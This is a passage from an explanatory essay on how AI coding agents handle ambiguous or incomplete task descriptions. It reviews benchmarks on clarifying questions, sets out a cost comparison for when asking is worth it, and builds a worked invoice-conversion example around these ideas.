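The rewrites lowered Pass@1 by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Much of that drop came from GPT-4, which lost 27 to 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks with every rewrite. No other model lost more than about 10 points on those tasks. Because GPT-4's loss was so similar across rewrites, it may have more to do with how the researchers ran the model than with ambiguity. Without GPT-4's BigCodeBench scores, the average loss is about 4.4 points.

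Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable. In one task, the original instruction was to return the product of a number's odd digits, and the rewritten instruction was to return "the product of the digits". A model that multiplies all the digits fails, but few programmers would do anything else or think to ask.

It is more worrying that programs GPT-4 wrote for the same description sometimes disagreed with each other. On the HumanEval tasks, 14% of pairs disagreed on at least one test when the description was the original, and 28% did when it was unclear. Two developers who send a model the same sentence can therefore get programs that behave differently, with no sign that the model had a choice to make.

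Asking the models whether a description was ambiguous didn't help much. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval descriptions that contained a word with two meanings, but it flagged the clear ones almost as often. About half of its warnings were false, roughly the same share as if it had called every description ambiguous.

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) compares incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory task descriptions. GPT-4 introduced these flaws into each description in HumanEval and MBPP, and five reviewers checked the altered descriptions. The table gives percentages of programs for two of the seven models on HumanEval.

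| Description | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: ran but wrong | Qwen2.5-32B: correct | Qwen2.5-32B: ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 | 24.4 | 86.0 | 11.0 |
| Incomplete | 45.1 | 53.7 | 61.1 | 31.1 |
| Ambiguous | 34.8 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 38.4 |
| Contradictory | 6.7 | 89.0 | 8.5 | 73.2 |

At least 95% of GPT-4's programs ran without an error, whatever the description. The unclear descriptions mostly produced silent failures, which a developer who only checked that the program ran would have missed. The results in the contradictory row reveal little about programming skill, because no program can fully satisfy a contradictory description. The right response was to point out the contradiction, but the tests gave no credit for that.

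Larbi and colleagues also argue that each type of flaw in a description produces its own kind of error. They associate incomplete descriptions with structural errors, such as invalid syntax or a value of the wrong type. They say ambiguous descriptions lead to code that relies on mistaken assumptions, for example by looking up an entry that doesn't exist, and contradictory descriptions lead to undefined names and invalid values.

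Their counts support only the first of these. Of 3,114 exceptions, 2,573 were type errors. Incomplete descriptions accounted for 37% of them, and the original descriptions for 22%. The link between ambiguity and missing dictionary entries is based on 18 errors. Undefined names and invalid values were most common with the original descriptions.

### Agents that can question a user

The models in these two studies are old, and newer ones probably guess better. But even a more capable model can't recover a condition that nobody wrote down, so researchers have also tested models that can ask for clarification.

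An early method, ClarifyGPT (2024), has a model write several programs for the same request and run them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, ClarifyGPT treats the request as unclear and asks a question. HumanEvalComm (2025) tested whether models ask useful questions about single functions. Newer benchmarks test coding agents, which can search a project before they ask. A second model, which has access to the full description, usually plays the user.

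*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to summaries that left out details such as error messages. When the prompt said only that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened issues, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. With a stronger prompt that called questions critical to success, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 18% of the shortened issues and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full ones. The stronger prompt had no effect on Qwen.

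In a separate test, the researchers required Sonnet 4 to ask questions about the shortened issues. It then solved 89% as many as it did with the full text. It could evidently use the answers, but it often didn't ask unless told to.

Noticing a gap is harder when it appears only partway through the work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half changes to software projects. One gap was the fallback value for when a parser (code that reads structured text) fails, much like the missing exchange rate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the query tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%, and no model reached 10% on the software tasks.

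The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that has a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, finds all four 13% of the time.

The paper's most useful result for robustness is that Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%, when it could read the query task but not explore the database. An agent writing the invoice job likewise has to open `get_rate` to discover that the function depends on a network service, so it should read the existing code before it asks questions.

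*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) has 100 tasks based on freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. The tests run each program through a fixed interface, such as a particular command and file format, which an agent may be unable to guess if it can't ask questions. Some of the rise from 6% must therefore come from learning such details rather than understanding the client better. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

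### Questions, examples and stated assumptions

A question is worth asking only if the answer would change the program. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) test for this in *CONTRA*. In their method, a model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards any that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, the method generates three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs for one answer agree on an output and most programs for the other agree on a different output.

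Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a set of programming-contest problems with details deleted, each paired with the question that would recover it. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of these questions on its own and 37% with CONTRA, and about half of the questions it asked with CONTRA matched a recorded one. With ClarifyGPT's method it asked 29%, but four out of five of its questions matched none. The scoring is strict, since a sensible question about some other detail doesn't count as a match.

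CONTRA could easily discard the most important question in the invoice job, which is whether the job may use yesterday's rate if the service doesn't answer. The programs for "yes" and "no" would give the same output for every invoice whose rate arrives on time, so the question would appear to make no difference unless one of the shared inputs simulated a timeout. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that failing this check doesn't prove that two answers lead to the same behaviour. For a robustness instruction, the inputs would have to include failures, which a set of quality scenarios could supply.

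Another approach is to show the user examples. TiCoder, which Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues published in 2024, generates tests and asks the user whether each one describes the intended behaviour. This lets the user judge a concrete case without reading code, and TiCoder uses the answers to rank candidate programs.

Two such examples are enough to separate the five invoice programs described at the start:

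1. The rate service never answers for an invoice of 500,000 yen. The invoice still gets a euro amount.
2. The rate service never answers for that invoice. The job moves on to the next one.

If the manager rejects the first example, that rules out both programs that substitute a rate. If she accepts the second, that also rules out the program that stops at the first timeout and the one that stops after three attempts, leaving only the program that sets invoices aside. But the model can use the examples only to choose among programs it has thought of. The manager may want three attempts and then a list, which none of the five programs provides.

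The model can also build a version and state its assumptions. For the invoice job, it might write in its summary, "If the rate service does not respond after three attempts, the job leaves the invoice unconverted and adds it to a list." The manager can accept this without replying.

The closest evidence comes from *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol on one-line requests for games, small apps and websites. Across three conditions, the model wrote the code directly, first wrote a requirements document based on its own assumptions, or questioned simulated users before writing that document. Each benchmark has its own scoring method, so only figures within a row are comparable.

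| Task | Request only | Document from assumptions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing the assumptions down helped even though nobody answered a question, and real answers helped more. But no user reviewed the document, so the middle column shows the value of planning, not of disclosure. Disclosure can also fail when the document is too long. The benchmark's own requirements documents average 193 requirements, and a manager could easily miss the line about yesterday's rate among that many.

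### Specifying everything or correcting along the way

A developer can settle every detail in advance, or try the program and report what is wrong. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 61 tasks with 12 models. In the first condition, the agent received all the requirements at once and had one session to meet them. In the second, it received them in stages. The third also used stages, but added reports of what was failing and allowed up to two corrections per stage. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three.

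The agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when everything was specified at the start, 51.6% when the requests came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received corrections. Staging also gave the agents more turns, and the corrections raised token use by another 47%. The improvement may therefore come from the extra turns and tokens, from the smaller steps or from the corrections themselves.

The result doesn't support starting with a vague request, because the simulated user knew the complete requirements all along and stated them clearly, one at a time. The failure reports came from tests of the requested behaviour, whereas a real user has to notice a problem before reporting it.

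That makes correction a poor way to find silent failures. A bill that is only slightly wrong may never prompt a complaint.

Corrections also often failed. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed after the agent's first attempt were fully working within two corrections. Of the previously working requirements, 11.4% failed a later check. In three-quarters of the runs that ended in failure, the agent either had not tested the part of the program the user would use or had tested a stand-in for it.

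Early questions can catch many of the missing requirements that would otherwise come up later. In the freelance conversations behind SWE-Clar, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. For the invoice job, it makes sense to settle how to treat missing rates before the first run and leave the layout of the list until the accountant has seen a first version.

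### When a question is worth its cost

CONTRA checks whether an answer would change the program, but it doesn't weigh the cost of a wrong guess against the cost of asking. A simple comparison of expected costs does. Let p be the chance that the model picks the wrong reading, C the cost if it does, and Q the cost of asking, including the delay. The model should ask when

p × C > Q.

Suppose the agent is deciding what to do with an invoice when no rate arrives, and is inclined to use yesterday's rate without marking the invoice. If the company needs the current rate, correcting the 20 wrong invoices from an ordinary night costs 4,000 euros. Answering a question would take 10 euros' worth of the manager's time. If there is a 30% chance that the company needs the current rate, the expected cost of not asking is 1,200 euros, so the agent should ask. It should ask even if it is 99% confident that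 yesterday's rate is acceptable, because the expected cost of 40 euros is still more than the 10 euros for an answer.

The agent might have no information about which column order the accountant prefers for the list. But if changing the order later costs 2 euros, a guess with a 50% chance of being wrong costs 1 euro on average. Asking would cost 9 euros more than guessing.

The formula compares asking with guessing silently. Disclosure adds another option, whose cost depends on whether anyone reads it in time. Suppose reading a one-line disclosure costs 1 euro, and the manager has a 90% chance of seeing it before the job first runs. If she objects, changing the program costs 8 euros. If she misses it, the company pays the full cost of one bad night. The expected cost is then

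1 + p × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × C).

The table compares using yesterday's rate with setting the invoices aside, and assumes that each choice has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the manager would have preferred yesterday's rate, setting 20 invoices aside wastes 100 euros of a clerk's time.

| What the agent does | Cost of one bad night if the choice is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uses yesterday's rate and says nothing | €4,000 | €1,200 |
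| Uses yesterday's rate and discloses it | €4,000 | €123 |
| Sets invoices aside and says nothing | €100 | €30 |
| Asks first | None | €10 |
| Sets invoices aside and discloses it | €100 | €6 |

Reporting the choice makes using yesterday's rate much less risky, but the agent should still ask first, because the manager might not read the summary in time and the company can't unsend a wrong bill. If the agent sets invoices aside instead, a clerk can still convert them the next morning. A mistake there does little harm and can be reversed, so the agent can go ahead and say what it chose. It has even more reason to go ahead if it is working overnight and a question would hold it up until morning.

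p is hard to estimate reliably because the models in these studies estimated their own uncertainty poorly. An agent could write ten versions of the program and count how many use an old rate, but all ten might contain the same bad assumption. A rough estimate is often enough, though. For an undisclosed old rate, the agent should ask whenever p is above 10/4,000, or one in 400.

### Four questions for a robustness instruction

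The requirements engineering methods and the trade-offs compared above suggest that a few questions would clarify what most robustness instructions mean. The questions below are inferred from that material, and nobody has tested them as a protocol. The last column gives a default to use if the user doesn't answer.

| Question | Answer for the invoice job | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures do you expect, and how long could they last? | Timeouts every night, and an all-night outage about once in 200 nights | Assume that anything outside the program can fail |
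| If the program can't get a correct result, is a wrong one worse than none? | Yes | Yes |
| Who must be told about a failure, and how soon? | The accountant on duty, by 06:00 | Whoever started the program, immediately |
| What may the program retry or substitute, and within what limits? | Retry the rate request, up to three attempts in all, and never substitute a rate | Retry only what is harmless to repeat, and substitute nothing |

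The second question is the most useful because it distinguishes the invoice job from the travel website, where an old exchange rate is better than an error message. Asking the third prevents the program from reporting a failure only in a log that nobody opens. The fourth matters most when an action has side effects, such as charging a card.

An agent can often answer the first question, and part of the fourth, by reading the code. It should then ask the rest in one message, because questions burden the user mainly by interrupting them.

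The defaults suit programs that can safely stop or leave work undone, but they would be dangerous in software that can't, such as a pacemaker's. The questions also leave out some things that "robust" can cover, such as attacks and sudden surges in use, so a developer worried about those needs to say so.

### Busy users, unsure users and poor questions

Users may find clarifying questions annoying, but there is little direct evidence on how much they mind them. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) reports that participants in its user studies strongly favored a coding assistant that asked clarifying questions over ordinary models. However, they may have preferred it for its answers rather than its questions.

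Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers working with agents for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. All 11 who were building something new controlled the design through a plan. They wrote the plan themselves, revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish their own. Such users might not mind four questions at the planning stage, and may have answered them already. The study didn't cover beginners, who are probably more likely to type "must not fail" without adding detail.

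Long rounds of questioning are harder to justify. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol typically questioned a vague simulated user for 14 or 15 rounds, and only 8% of its questions to such users revealed a requirement. If each question takes 2 euros' worth of the user's time, each useful answer costs 25 euros. An agent could reasonably stop after two or three questions that reveal no requirements, then disclose its assumptions.

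The yield is also low because users may not know the answer. Across six models, 45% of questions to precise, expert users drew out a requirement, compared with 18% of questions to vague users. Even the vague users were simulated and had a complete requirements document to consult, whereas a real finance manager may never have thought about outages.

It helps to ask about consequences rather than technical details. In Ambig-SWE, DeepSeek-V2 wasted turns on details that the person who reported the issue was unlikely to know. The manager may have no opinion on retry intervals, but she can say whether a late bill is worse than a wrong one, and she can accept or reject an example. If she still doesn't know, the agent should take the option that is easiest to undo and tell her what it did. If only half of such questions get a usable answer, the rule becomes to ask when half of p × C exceeds Q.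 For yesterday's rate, half of p × C is 600 euros and Q is 10, so the agent should still ask.

Models also ask poor questions. In HiL-Bench, the share of questions that were relevant to a planted gap ranged from 26% to 57% across models. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions and finding more of the gaps. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds of tasks it hadn't trained on.

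A fixed list of questions avoids part of the problem, because the model doesn't have to invent them. A developer can put the list in a project's instruction file, though agents often ignored logging requests placed in such files. The list may also conflict with other instructions, such as the instruction in OpenAI's sample Codex prompt not to end with a question unless "truly blocked". The developer would need to add that the agent counts as blocked if it doesn't know whether a wrong result is worse than no result and can't choose an option that is easy to undo.
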